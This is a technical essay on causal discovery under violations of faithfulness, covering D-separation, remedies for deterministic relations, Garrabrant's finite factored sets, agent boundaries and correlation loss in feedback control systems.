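Recent papers disagree about whether D-separation covers the chain X → Y → Z. Günther and colleagues write that it describes the additional independences, while Garrabrant and colleagues write that it does not cover their example of the mean, which has the same form. The original definition supports Günther and colleagues. The only path between Y and Z is the arrow Y → Z. Y is on that path and X determines Y, so conditioning on X blocks the path. Garrabrant and colleagues' claim would follow if only variables strictly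 between the two ends could block a path, but the definition does not exclude the ends. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) restates the 1990 version of the rule, which explicitly lists determined end variables.

*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes an older procedure that gives the same answer. The procedure replaces the arrows out of a deterministic variable with arrows from its parents, unless that variable is in the conditioning set. To test whether Y and Z are independent given X, the analyst replaces Y → Z with X → Z. The graph becomes Y ← X → Z, in which X blocks the only path between Y and Z.

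Mooij proves that D-separation is equivalent to ordinary d-separation with a larger conditioning set, and credits this result to the AI coding tool Claude Code. To build the larger set, the analyst starts with the original conditioning set and keeps adding deterministic variables whose parents are all in the set until none are left to add. The analyst then checks ordinary d-separation using the enlarged set, also counting a path as blocked when one of its ends is in that set.

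Garrabrant and colleagues are right that D-separation misses some independences. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes it as complete with respect to its inputs, which are each variable's parents and a list of the deterministic variables, but not the functions themselves. For example, given the mean of three measurements and any two of them, the third is determined and therefore independent of everything else. D-separation misses this because it only follows determination from parents to children.

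D-separation also offers limited help in choosing between the two graphs for the cell when the true graph is unknown. Under D-separation, X → Y → Z implies that X and Z are independent given Y and that Y and Z are independent given X, whereas Y ← X → Z implies only the second. Finding both independences favours the first graph, as long as neither is a coincidence. This works because two nutrient levels share each receptor state. If f were one-to-one, Y would also determine X, both independences would hold under either graph, and no independence test could tell the graphs apart.

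### Choosing a remedy

Several methods try to recover a graph despite deterministic relations. They make different assumptions, and only one of them recovers the whole chain.

| Remedy | Main assumptions | Result for X → Y → Z |
|---|---|---|
| Remove determined variables | Nothing of interest is lost with them | An edge between X and Z, without Y |
| Skip tests whose conditioning set determines one of the two variables | The variables that determine another are its direct causes | The correct chain, unless f is one-to-one |
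| Look for information equivalence | The data are sufficient to detect every dependence involved | Both edges to Z kept, one of them wrongly |
| Linear methods for mixed systems | Effects are linear, and each effect has a source of variation that its cause lacks | None, because Y has no source that X lacks |
| Compare the input distribution with the function | The two are unrelated, and the function is not linear | At most the direction of X → Y |

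Removing determined variables is the simplest choice, and it suits summaries such as the mean. But Mabrouk and colleagues point out that separations can disappear, as the boundary does when the analyst removes the receptor, and that the remaining tests can become much harder. Suppose one variable is the XOR of ten bits, and another, W, depends on it and on two further bits. With the XOR variable in the model, an analyst can test W's dependence on its causes with a table of 16 cells. Without it, the table needs 8,192 cells, and few datasets could fill them.

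The second remedy keeps every variable but drops the misleading tests. It identifies them using conditional entropy, since H(Y|X) = 0 exactly when X determines Y. In the cell, H(Y|X) is zero, so the algorithm skips the test of Y against Z given X and keeps the edge Y – Z. H(X|Y) is 1 bit, so the algorithm runs the test of X against Z given Y and correctly deletes the edge X – Z.

Skipping tests can leave too many edges. Mabrouk and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier algorithm by Wei Luo and a diamond-shaped graph, in which X affects Y and Z, which together determine T. X and T are independent given Y and Z, but because Y and Z determine T, Luo's algorithm skips the test and keeps a false edge between X and T. Mabrouk and colleagues add a rule that removes such an edge when X remains connected to all the variables that determine T. They also direct edges from the determining variables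 to the determined variable, and direct that variable's other edges away from it. For the cell, this gives the complete chain X → Y → Z.

They tested the method on 750 datasets from randomly generated networks of 10 to 50 variables, 1 to 15 of them deterministic. It recovered about 15% more of the true connections than one specialised competitor and 25% more than Luo's method. These results depend on the assumption that a variable's determinants are its causes, which cannot be checked with conditional entropy. For example, with three measurements and their mean, each of the four variables is an exact function of the other three. As with infiltration, a short log with many variables contains too few repeats to estimate conditional entropy, so the algorithm would find determinism everywhere and skip most of its tests.

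Jan Lemeire and colleagues' method, which Mabrouk and colleagues summarise, looks directly for information equivalence, the pattern that breaks the intersection property. Two variables are information equivalent with respect to a third if each depends on the third but becomes independent of it given the other. When the algorithm finds this pattern, it does not delete the edge. The method covers more cases than the entropy test. Suppose two sensors have separate random errors but always agree on whether the nutrient level is high or low, and the cell responds only to that. Neither sensor determines the other, yet they are information equivalent with respect to the cell's response. Mabrouk and colleagues found, however, that independence tests often missed true equivalences.

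*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) presents a different approach for linear systems. It models each observed variable as a weighted sum of other variables and independent hidden sources. Most linear methods require every variable to have its own source, which rules out deterministic relations. This method only requires each effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. If the sources are non-Gaussian, for example, independent component analysis can recover how they mix in the observed variables. Under further conditions, which Yang and colleagues show to be necessary and sufficient, the method then recovers the direction and strength of every effect, even when several variables share a hidden cause.

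The assumption excludes Y = f(X), since Y then has no source that X lacks. It permits Y = (X₁ + X₂)/2, the mean of two independent measurements, because Y then contains two sources and each measurement contains only one. But the equations Z = Y + N and Z = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + N, where N is noise, produce identical data, so an effect of the mean on Z cannot meet the conditions for unique recovery. An analyst might prefer the first equation because the second needs two coefficients to be exactly equal, but this argument is the measure-zero defence of faithfulness and has the same weakness.

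The last remedy in the table is for two variables that determine each other, a case where independence tests fail completely. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues developed it in *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012). In Yang and colleagues' summary, it requires that the function from cause to effect contain no information about the distribution of the cause, and vice versa. For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y = X². Half of the values of Y fall below 0.25, where the squaring function is flattest. If Y were the cause, its distribution would have to fit the square-root function in just the way that makes X uniform, which would be a strange coincidence. So X is probably the cause. The method does not work for linear relations.

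This method is risky to apply to organisms because natural selection can fit a function to the distribution of its input. Suppose selection has tuned a receptor so that the cell uses all its response levels equally often. The receptor's output is then uniform even though the nutrient level is not, and the method would wrongly infer that the receptor's output causes the nutrient level.

Without an assumption that excludes coincidences, observational data cannot distinguish a deterministic variable's effects from those of its parents. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) explains that the parents can replace the variable in any conditional distribution, so only an intervention that breaks the deterministic relation can identify the variable's effects. The paper's method, which uses interventional data, also worked well on graphs in which every variable except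 the final effects was deterministic.

### Using prior knowledge about the relations

In a simulation, the analyst often knows in advance which variables are functions of which. Günther and colleagues also know such a relation in advance when they combine datasets, such as records of river runoff from several catchments. They add a label for each dataset to account for unmeasured differences between catchments. The label determines every fixed property of a catchment, including its altitude, so conditioning on the label would make altitude look irrelevant to runoff. Their algorithm therefore first finds which measured properties affect runoff, then tests whether the label adds anything beyond them.

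In pooled runs of a noiseless simulation, the run number and the time step together determine the complete state, so no test should condition on both.

Another option is to group variables that determine each other. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the components of a vector while still holding between vectors. Treating X and Y in the cell as one variable gives a faithful graph in which the pair affects Z. But this graph cannot show whether the receptor screens off the nutrient, because both are in the same node.

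An algorithm can also recover the right graph by avoiding the test that would give a misleading result. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a linear example in which two directly connected variables become independent given two others, one of which is an effect further downstream. The algorithm identifies that effect and leaves it out of later conditioning sets, so it never runs the misleading test. This does not help with the cell, where the misleading test conditions on X, which comes before both Y and Z.

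### Relations that are almost exact

Few measured systems contain perfectly deterministic relations, and a small amount of noise makes the true graph faithful in principle, but conditional independence tests can need far more data than the analyst has. In the introduction's version of the cell, the nutrient is either present or absent, and the receptor is sometimes wrong. Once the nutrient is known, the receptor still gives some information about the interior, but only through the cases where receptor and nutrient disagree.

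| How often the receptor is wrong | What it reveals about the interior once the nutrient is known | Observations needed for about 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.21 bits | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.025 bits | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 bits | 20,000 |
| Never | 0 | No number is enough |

A more reliable receptor makes the arrow from receptor to interior harder to detect. With a few hundred observations and a receptor that is wrong one time in a thousand, the PC algorithm will usually delete that arrow, as it does in the deterministic case.

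Adding random noise to the log does not solve the problem. Suppose an analyst randomly changes some of the recorded receptor values in the deterministic version. The recorded receptor is still independent of the interior given the nutrient level, since the added errors have no effect on the cell. But the nutrient level and the interior are no longer independent given the recorded receptor, because the nutrient level now predicts the true receptor state better than the record does. PC will delete the edge from receptor to interior and keep the one from nutrient to interior, wrongly suggesting that the receptor does not affect the interior. The analyst has to add the noise to the simulation itself, which is a form of intervention, so that the interior responds to the receptor's errors.

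Continuous systems produce near-deterministic relations without any special design. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* mentions neighbouring points on a spatial grid, which have almost the same values, and deterministic systems such as the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection. The first Lorenz equation is

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

where σ is a constant, usually 10. Rearranging it gives y = x + (dx/dt)/σ. Two closely spaced values of x are enough to estimate dx/dt, and therefore y. So if an analyst conditions on the last two values of x, y adds almost nothing to a prediction of the next one, and a test is likely to delete the arrow from y to x even though y appears in the equation for x.

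This is a simple case of delay embedding, in which a list of past values of one variable stands in for the complete state of a system. It can also distort a boundary test. If x is inside the proposed boundary and y is outside, adding past values of x to the interior will shrink the measured infiltration towards zero, even though y's influence on x has not changed.

### How much near-violations cost

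In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured how often near-violations occur and how they affect causal discovery with neural networks. They used the threshold version of faithfulness from the introduction and measured dependence by partial rank correlation. They generated random graphs with nonlinear effects and added noise to every variable. Even for sparse graphs of six variables, only about half of the distributions met a threshold of λ = 0.03, and about a fifth met λ = 0.1. The proportion fell as the graphs became larger or denser.

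An experiment on 90 datasets with five variables each tested how much data the method needs. It scored every possible graph, using separately trained networks for every possible set of parents. This is far too slow for practical use, but it removes errors from an incomplete search. With 80 observations, the method recovered the correct graph (up to arrow directions that cannot be determined by independence tests) for 6 of the 90 datasets. It succeeded for 26 with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500, and only 35 with 8,000. The datasets that needed 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05.

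Olko and colleagues then tested four published methods on random graphs of 10 variables, using 8,000 observations from each of 90 distributions. The methods made clearly more errors on distributions with a lower λ (rank correlation −0.46), but λ leaves most of the variation in errors unexplained. Two of the methods stopped improving, one after 250 observations and the other after 800. If weak dependences were the only obstacle, more data should have kept helping, so some of the errors probably come from the methods themselves.

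Every variable in this benchmark had its own noise, so none was an exact function of the others. The results therefore measure the harm from weak dependences in systems that satisfy faithfulness exactly. With a deterministic relation like the one in the cell, λ would be zero, and no amount of observational data would make the true graph faithful.

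## Using factored spaces when variables determine one another

An analyst facing deterministic relations can also give up the causal graph. Scott Garrabrant developed the main alternative at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he points out that Pearl's methods assume somebody has already chosen the variables. That choice can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. The analyst could instead include every variable that can be defined on the possible states of the world, but many of these are functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly. Garrabrant's finite factored sets allow such variables, and the factored space models that he, Wache and colleagues proposed in 2024 develop the same idea.

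### Background variables and histories

In a factored space, each state is a combination of values for the background variables, and every combination is possible. Any function of the state is a derived variable. The history of a derived variable is the smallest set of background variables whose values determine it.

Modeling the cell whose receptor Y detects a high nutrient level X requires three background variables. One is X itself, with four levels. The other two, each with two values, are Z_off, what the interior does if the receptor is off, and Z_on, what it does if the receptor is on. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The receptor is a function of X, so its history is {X}. The interior Z equals Z_on or Z_off depending on the receptor, so its history contains all three background variables.

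Conditioning can enlarge a history. Suppose the background variables are two coins, and the history of the first coin contains only that coin. If an observer learns that the coins landed the same way, only two states remain, both heads and both tails. Either coin now determines the first coin's value, so there is no unique smallest set that determines it. The definition resolves this with a second condition, called disintegration.

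A set of background variables disintegrates an event if combining the values of those variables from any state in the event with all other values from any other state in the event always gives a state in the event. The first coin alone does not disintegrate the event that the coins match, because taking the first coin from "both heads" and the second from "both tails" gives one head and one tail. The history of a variable given an event is the smallest set of background variables that both determines the variable within the event and disintegrates the event. Given that the coins match, the history of the first coin is therefore both coins.

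Two variables X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, the histories of X and Y share no background variable. The two coins are structurally independent until we condition on whether they match.

A variable that is constant within an event has an empty history there, and an empty history overlaps with nothing. The cell's histories show how this deals with deterministic relations:

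| Variable | Nothing known | Receptor known to be on | Nutrient known to be at its highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient level X | {X} | {X} | Empty |
| Receptor Y | {X} | Empty | Empty |
| Interior Z | {X, Z_off, Z_on} | {Z_on} | {Z_on} |

The nutrient and the interior share no history once the receptor is known, and neither do the receptor and the interior once the nutrient is known. The same holds for the other values. The factored space therefore implies both independences that no causal graph over X, Y and Z could represent faithfully.

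### The completeness theorem

The main theorem, for finite spaces, is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z in every probability distribution that factorises over the space. A distribution factorises if it makes all the background variables independent of one another.

By the theorem, X and Y are independent given Z under every choice of probabilities for the background variables if and only if the histories of X and Y are disjoint for every value of Z. Comparing histories therefore identifies every independence that follows from the functions and the independence of the background variables.

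This generalises the soundness and completeness of d-separation. The simpler cell, with graph E → B → V, has five binary background variables: the nutrient E, the receptor's response to each value of E, and the interior's response to each value of B. If these five variables are independent, varying their probabilities produces exactly the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for the graph. So structural independence in this space matches d-separation in the graph. For example, when the receptor is on, V depends only on the interior's response to an active receptor, which is not in the history of E.

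A sum is harder to represent in a graph. Let X and Y be independent bits, let S = X + Y, and let Z = S + N, where N is independent noise. Z is independent of X and Y given S, and independent of S given X and Y, but it depends on all three. By the intersection property, any graph with both conditional independences would also make Z independent of X, Y and S, so no graph is faithful to this distribution. In a factored space with background variables X, Y and N, the history of S is {X, Y}. Given X and Y, S is constant, so its history is empty. Given S = 1, X and Y must differ, so each has the history {X, Y}, while Z has the history {N}. Given S = 0 or S = 2, X and Y are constant, so their histories are empty. Both independences therefore follow without deciding whether S causes Z or summarizes its causes.

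The theorem also covers the independence that D-separation misses among three measurements and their mean. Given the mean and two of the measurements, the third has an empty history.

A particular distribution can still make two variables independent by accident when their histories overlap. For example, A is independent of A XOR B when B is a fair coin. As in Meek's result for graphs, the distributions that create these accidental independences have measure zero, but the same objection applies, because a regulator or natural selection may produce exactly those probabilities.

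### Inferring an order from independence

Histories also define a kind of time, without referring to a clock. X is structurally before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor.

Garrabrant uses factored spaces to infer a direction from only two recorded bits, A and C. Let B be 1 when A and C differ and 0 otherwise, so that any two of the three bits determine the third. Suppose the data show that A and B are independent and that B is not constant. B and C together determine A, so A's history lies within their combined histories. Because A and B are independent, their histories don't overlap, so A's history must lie within C's. By the same argument, B's history also lies within C's, and it is not empty because B is not constant. C's history therefore contains all of A's and more, so A is strictly before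 C.

For example, if A is 1 with probability 0.3 and B is independently 1 with probability 0.1, then B is independent of A but not of C. A graph over A and C alone would not determine the direction, because both A → C and C → A allow them to be dependent. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the result for structural causal models, where A must be an ancestor of C in the model's graph if the independence is structural.

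The argument assumes that the observed independence is structural rather than accidental. If A is a fair coin, C is also independent of B, even though B determines whether C differs from A. If both independences were structural, B's history would have to lie within C's and also share nothing with it, which is impossible unless B is constant. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to treat a uniform distribution over four states, in which all three bits are fair and pairwise independent. A uniform distribution is therefore a bad choice for inferring an unknown factorisation, although it is good for finding leaks in a known mechanism.

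Garrabrant also uses the order to compare concepts. Suppose a symbol's colour, blue or green, and its number, 0 or 1, are chosen independently. An observer could instead describe the symbol with the invented concept "bleen", which covers blue 0s and green 1s. Colour and number are each strictly before bleen, which supports the intuition that they are more basic.

### A deterministic system in three bits

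For a deterministic dynamical system, the analyst can use the independent parts of the starting state as background variables and treat every later state as a function of them. Take an interior V, a boundary B and an environment E, each a single bit. At every step, the interior becomes V XOR B, the boundary becomes V XOR E, and the environment becomes E XOR B. Interior and environment never act on each other directly. With subscripts for the time step:

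| Step | Interior | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V₀ | B₀ | E₀ |
| 1 | V₀ XOR B₀ | V₀ XOR E₀ | E₀ XOR B₀ |
| 2 | B₀ XOR E₀ | V₀ XOR E₀ | V₀ XOR B₀ |

The history of each entry is the set of starting bits that appear in it. The interior at step 2 does not depend on its starting state, because V₀ affects it through both V₁ and B₁, and the two effects cancel. A causal graph unrolled over time contains both paths, so the independence of V₀ and V₂ violates faithfulness. In the factored space, this independence is structural because the histories of V₀ and V₂, which are {V₀} and {B₀, E₀}, do not overlap.

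Structural time differs from clock time here. V₀ is not structurally before V₂, and V₂ and E₁ count as simultaneous because they have the same history.

Two boundary tests give different answers for this system. The first checks whether the environment at one step affects the interior at the next, given the interior and boundary at the earlier step. It does not, whatever the distribution over starting states, because the earlier interior and boundary determine the later interior and so leave it with an empty history.

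The second test checks whether the interior and environment at step 1 are independent given the boundary at step 1. B₁ reveals whether V₀ and E₀ match, so conditioning on it makes them dependent, as in the example of the two coins. Given B₁, the histories of V₁ and E₁ both contain all three starting bits, so the test fails. If the starting bits are fair coins, V₁ and E₁ share one bit of information given B₁, even though all influence between the two sides passes through the boundary. Conditioning only on the earlier value B₀ would make V₁ and E₁ independent, because their histories would then be {V₀} and {E₀}.

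Without conditioning, V₁ and E₁ are statistically independent when the starting bits are fair coins, even though both histories contain B₀. This independence is also accidental, because V₁ and E₁ have about 0.09 bits of mutual information if each starting bit is 1 with probability 0.9.

Histories don't depend on the probabilities, so an analyst who has read the complete log can still compute them from the program's rules. A statistical test on the single logged trajectory, by contrast, would find everything independent. To use histories, the analyst doesn't need to decide how likely each starting state is, only which of its features can vary independently.

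The choice of background variables still matters. In the Lenia world that contains one creature at a random position and direction, the cells are not independent at the start, but the background variables could be the creature's position and direction, with each cell a function of them. Either half of the creature again determines the other half, so a boundary down the middle passes the test. If every cell is a background variable instead, the space includes all possible arrangements of cells, most of which contain no creature.

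Histories also grow quickly in larger systems. In the Game of Life, one of the examples in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, a cell's state after t steps can depend on a square of (2t + 1)² starting cells, which is 441 cells after 10 steps. Two cells 20 places apart in a row can therefore have overlapping histories from step 10 onwards. In the Lorenz equations, each of the three variables depends on all three starting values at any later time. The theory then implies no unconditional independence between later states, whatever boundary the analyst proposes.

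### Finding the background variables

In a simulation, the analyst can often read a plausible set of background variables from the program. With measured data, the analyst has to infer the set, and the number of candidates can be enormous. Garrabrant counts 4 factorisations of a set of four states, 1,681 for eight states and more than 181 billion for sixteen. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorisation, in which the whole state is a single background variable. In that case, two variables are structurally independent only if at least one of them is constant.

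The right space may also contain states that the data cannot distinguish. In Garrabrant's second example, independences among three recorded bits imply that the first is before the second and the second before the third. The bits have eight combinations, but the space he uses to show that the independences are consistent has twelve states. An analyst can always add hidden states, so the search has no obvious stopping point. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if an order follows from a given list of independences. In a comment on *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation*, a researcher later reported writing up a decidability result for the finite case, but efficient inference was still to come.

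The original theorem applies only to finite spaces, which excludes real-valued variables. Having infinitely many background variables is a more basic problem. In an infinite sequence of coin flips, the events "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every coin, so they should count as structurally dependent. But whenever the flips are independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two events are statistically independent.

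*Countably Factored Spaces* extends history and structural time to infinite sequences of background variables whose values lie in compact metric spaces, such as bounded closed intervals of real numbers. *A Theory of Structural Independence* proves a version of the theorem for any independent family of random variables. It considers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under a reference distribution. These extensions let the theory apply to differential equations, but they do not make the histories of a well-mixed system any smaller.

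### Boundaries, inputs and interventions

Factored spaces widen the search for a boundary rather than singling one out, because every function of the state is a candidate. Three bits have eight joint states, which can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways, and each way defines a variable. Many of these variables make useless boundaries. For example, conditioning on a variable that records the complete state leaves every other variable with an empty history, so it separates everything from everything else.

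Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, had reached a similar view by 2023. According to a summary of his position that he commented on, he knew of no existing framework, including finite factored sets, that could represent boundaries. His *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (20 November 2023) presented an argument against Markov blankets by Sam Eisenstat, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on factored space models. Eisenstat argued that a fixed set of locations cannot follow an agent that moves in response to events. Demski withdrew the argument after John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable and need not be a set of nodes in a causal graph. Demski did not mention factored sets when he withdrew it.

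Demski still doubted that such a blanket would have causal properties, which Critch's definition needs to distinguish inputs from outputs. Factored spaces partly address this concern. The temperature of an animal's skin, wherever the animal is, is a derived variable with a history, so it has a place in structural time. But someone must first write down the function that locates the skin.

Garrabrant also defines what it means for an agent to observe something, which gives a partial account of inputs. The definition represents the agent as a variable for its available options. The agent observes another variable if its options are structurally independent of that variable and can be divided into separate parts, one for each of the variable's values. The part for a given value must not affect anything the agent cares about when the variable takes a different value.

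This definition distinguishes the receptor from the nutrient in the cell with four nutrient levels. Let the agent's options be the interior's two responses, Z_off and Z_on, and let the agent care about the interior's state Z. Z_on makes no difference to Z when the receptor is off, and Z_off makes none when it is on, so the interior observes the receptor. To observe the nutrient level, the interior would need a separate part for each of the four levels, but Z_off operates at both low levels and Z_on at both high ones. If each receptor state corresponded to exactly one nutrient level, the interior would observe both the receptor and the nutrient, and the definition would no longer distinguish them.

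The definition still can't show that the receptor physically carries the influence. If the receptor were disconnected and an unrecorded sensor with the same threshold drove the interior, the factored space would be identical. Only an experimenter who switched the receptor on at a low nutrient level could tell the difference, and no state in the space represents that experiment. To represent it, the analyst would have to add a background variable for the experimenter's switch and specify how the interior responds to it. The three-bit system has the same limitation. Holding B₁ fixed would block one of the two cancelling routes and make V₂ depend on V₀, but the history of V₂ doesn't show this.

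## Handling regulators and data taken at equilibrium

In the three-bit system, the interior's starting value had no effect on its value two steps later because two routes happened to cancel. Control systems produce such cancellations reliably, because keeping one variable constant means offsetting everything else that acts on it. Room thermostats (borderline agents at most), cruise controls and the mechanisms that regulate body temperature all do this. As a result, some of the strongest causal links in these systems produce very weak correlations in the data.

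### Correlations in a control loop

Richard Kennaway's *When causation does not imply correlation* simulates a very simple controller. The perception P is the quantity that the controller measures and keeps close to a reference value R. The output O is the controller's action, and the disturbance D is everything else that affects P:

dO/dt = k(R − P),  P = O + D

The output O rises while the perception is too low and falls while it is too high, at a speed that depends on the gain k. O is therefore a running total of past errors, and engineers call this integral control. The disturbance affects the perception directly and the output only through the perception.

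With a gain of 100, the controller corrects a sudden disturbance in about 0.01 seconds. Kennaway held R at 0, let D vary randomly and smoothly on a timescale of about a second, and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Perception and disturbance | Yes, from disturbance to perception | 0.043 |
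| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Output and disturbance have no direct link but are almost perfectly negatively correlated, while the directly linked pairs are almost uncorrelated. From these correlations, the PC algorithm would probably keep only the edge between output and disturbance, leaving perception unconnected. A test based on mutual information would do no better, because the signals are Gaussian and zero correlation between simultaneous values therefore means independence.

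A short calculation explains all three numbers. With R = 0, the first equation gives P = −(1/k) dO/dt, so the perception is proportional to the rate of change of the output. The average of O × dO/dt over a run equals the change in O²/2 divided by the length of the run. O is bounded, so this average approaches zero as the run gets longer, and O and P are uncorrelated.

Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the correlation between perception and disturbance equals the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. The standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, so the correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. This correlation is small but real, although Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length. It shrinks as control improves. O cancels almost all the variation in D, so the correlation between them is −0.999.

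The correlations are still hard to interpret when the reference R also varies. When R varied independently of the disturbance D, the output correlated at about 0.7 with R and with the perception P, and at about −0.7 with D. Its correlation with the error R − P, the only variable that directly drives the output, was −0.002.

### Is the missing correlation a coincidence?

The calculation for O and P does not depend on the gain or on how the disturbance varies. Kennaway uses this to answer the measure-zero defence of faithfulness. The output and the perception will still be uncorrelated if an analyst changes k or collects a thousand times as much data.

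This answer requires a running total that doesn't leak. If it leaks, so that dO/dt = k(R − P) − λO, the correlation between output and perception becomes −λ/k times the ratio of their standard deviations. For the simulated system, a leak with a time constant of 10 seconds gives a correlation of about −0.02, which Kennaway would count as zero, and a time constant of 1 second gives about −0.23. Perfect integrators are the special case λ = 0, so a defender of faithfulness could reply that they have measure zero too.

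But a leaky controller leaves a lasting error whenever the disturbance is constant, so engineers have a reason to set the leak to zero, the value at which the correlation disappears. The process that sets the parameter in the example of the city's roads and police also favours the value that removes the correlation.

A ball in a bowl also resists disturbances, but it produces very different correlations. When somebody pushes the ball slowly, it climbs the side until gravity balances the push. The ball's position and the restoring force are then both proportional to the push, so all three are perfectly correlated. Kennaway attributes the contrast to active control, but an active controller can behave like the ball. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) shows that if the output is proportional to the present error, with no running total, the system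 settles at a point that depends on both the disturbance and the gain. A running total of the errors removes the correlation between output and perception.

### Sampling fast enough

A correlation can disappear without feedback or cancellation, as it does in a capacitor. The current through a capacitor is I = C dV/dt, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance. If a power supply sets the voltage, the voltage causes the current through a single physical mechanism. The two are still uncorrelated over a long run, for the same reason that O and P are.

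Kennaway varied the voltage randomly and smoothly, so that values more than one time unit apart were uncorrelated. When current is plotted against voltage at closely spaced times, the points form visible curves. With less than one sample per time unit, they form a round cloud, and the mutual information between the recorded values tends to zero as the sampling interval grows. No amount of such data can show that the voltage and the current are connected.

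Two voltage readings taken close together are enough to recover the relation between voltage and current, because their difference divided by the time between them is approximately I/C. But the readings do not show which quantity causes the other. Some power supplies fix the current instead of the voltage, and then the current causes the voltage, although the equation is the same. To determine the causal direction, the analyst has to know which quantity the supply's dial controls, or turn the dial and observe what changes.

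Closely spaced samples help with the controller too. Over a short step, the output changes by −kP times the step length, so the perception is almost perfectly correlated with the change in output. But the output mirrors the disturbance, so the perception is almost as strongly correlated with the change in disturbance. To separate the two changes, the analyst needs several samples within the controller's settling time of 0.01 seconds. After a sudden disturbance, the perception jumps and the output catches up over the next few samples. With one sample every 0.1 seconds, both changes appear in the same interval.

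Kennaway criticises a method for learning cyclic models whose developers recommend sampling at intervals longer than any transient effect. Sampling this way may simplify the statistics, but in these systems only the transients show how the variables are connected.

Fast sampling also fails if the analyst still compares simultaneous values. Kennaway repeated the simulation with a gain of 1 and a disturbance that varied over 0.1 seconds, too fast for the controller to counteract. Output and perception remained uncorrelated, because one is proportional to the rate of change of the other.

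### Regulation and the boundary

If an analyst treats the controller's output O as the inside of an agent, the perception P as its boundary and the disturbance D as its environment, the division is causally correct, since the environment affects the output only through the perception. But the perception is not a statistical blanket, because O = P − D, so once P is known, the output and the disturbance determine each other.

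Critch's infiltration does better in that it is correctly zero, since the next output depends only on the present output and perception (with R fixed). But the present output and perception also determine the disturbance, so infiltration could not have been above zero, and the result is uninformative.

This is a problem for finding agents in observational data. Keeping important variables steady as the environment changes is one of the main things that make a system look like an agent, and the better a system does this, the weaker the correlation between its sensor and its environment.

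Measuring the disturbance D helps only if the measurement is nearly complete. An analyst who knows all of D can see that the output O plus D equals the perception P exactly. Kennaway also simulated an analyst who could measure only 90% of the variance of D. The correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part of D was then 0.132 instead of 1, because the unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.318, much larger than P's 0.046.

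An experimenter can use the missing correlation to look for a regulator. In the Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway takes from William Powers's work on perception and control, the experimenter applies a disturbance that should affect some variable through a known physical route. If the variable barely moves, something may be regulating it. Any other variable that changes in a way that opposes the disturbance may be the regulator's output. The disturbance has to be weak and slow enough for the regulator to counteract.

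The test does not show how the regulator works. A candle next to a thermostat reduces the furnace's output and cools the rest of the room. An experimenter who did not know about the thermostat might look for a candle detector, although the thermostat responds only to the temperature at its location.

Setting the controlled variable directly is harder than disturbing it. A weak push is just another disturbance, and the controller compensates for it. To hold the perception P at 0.1, the experimenter has to overpower the controller, and in Kennaway's simulation the output then falls by 10 units every second until the experiment ends. This reveals the influence of perception on output, but it takes the controller far outside its normal range. It is safer to disconnect the output from the controller and vary it by hand. The perception then changes one for one with the output, which reveals the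 influence of output on perception.

### Systems that have settled

Many datasets contain a single measurement of each cell, patient or machine, taken after its response to any treatment has finished. Some effects will have disappeared by then. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour that grows towards a fixed maximum size. On day 10, a treatment reduces it by about 60%, roughly to its size on day 0. The tumour then regrows along the same curve, ten days behind. With the growth constants from the paper's illustrations, the treated tumour is smaller than an untreated one by about 0.32 units immediately after treatment, 0.06 units after 20 days and less than 0.001 units after 50 days. Although the treatment worked, treatment and tumour size are by then practically independent, which violates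 faithfulness.

In that example the treatment happens once. Under perfect adaptation, a variable returns to its old value even though an input has changed permanently. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) gives several examples. In its model of a viral infection, the immune response grows whenever the number of infected cells is above 2.5 (in the model's units) and shrinks whenever it is below. The number of infected cells therefore settles at 2.5, however quickly the body produces new cells for the virus to infect.

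Their main example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain:

d(level)/dt = c₁ (inflow − outflow)

d(pressure)/dt = c₂ (g · c₃ · level − pressure)

d(outflow)/dt = c₄ (c₅ · drain · pressure − outflow)

Here g is the strength of gravity, "drain" is the size of the drain, and c₁ to c₅ are positive constants. The tap sets the inflow. Shrinking the drain lowers the outflow, so water accumulates. The rising water increases the pressure, which raises the outflow until it equals the inflow again. With Blom and Mooij's parameters, reducing the drain from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the pressure from 5.2 to 7.8 and the level from 4.3 to 6.5, but the outflow returns to exactly 5.

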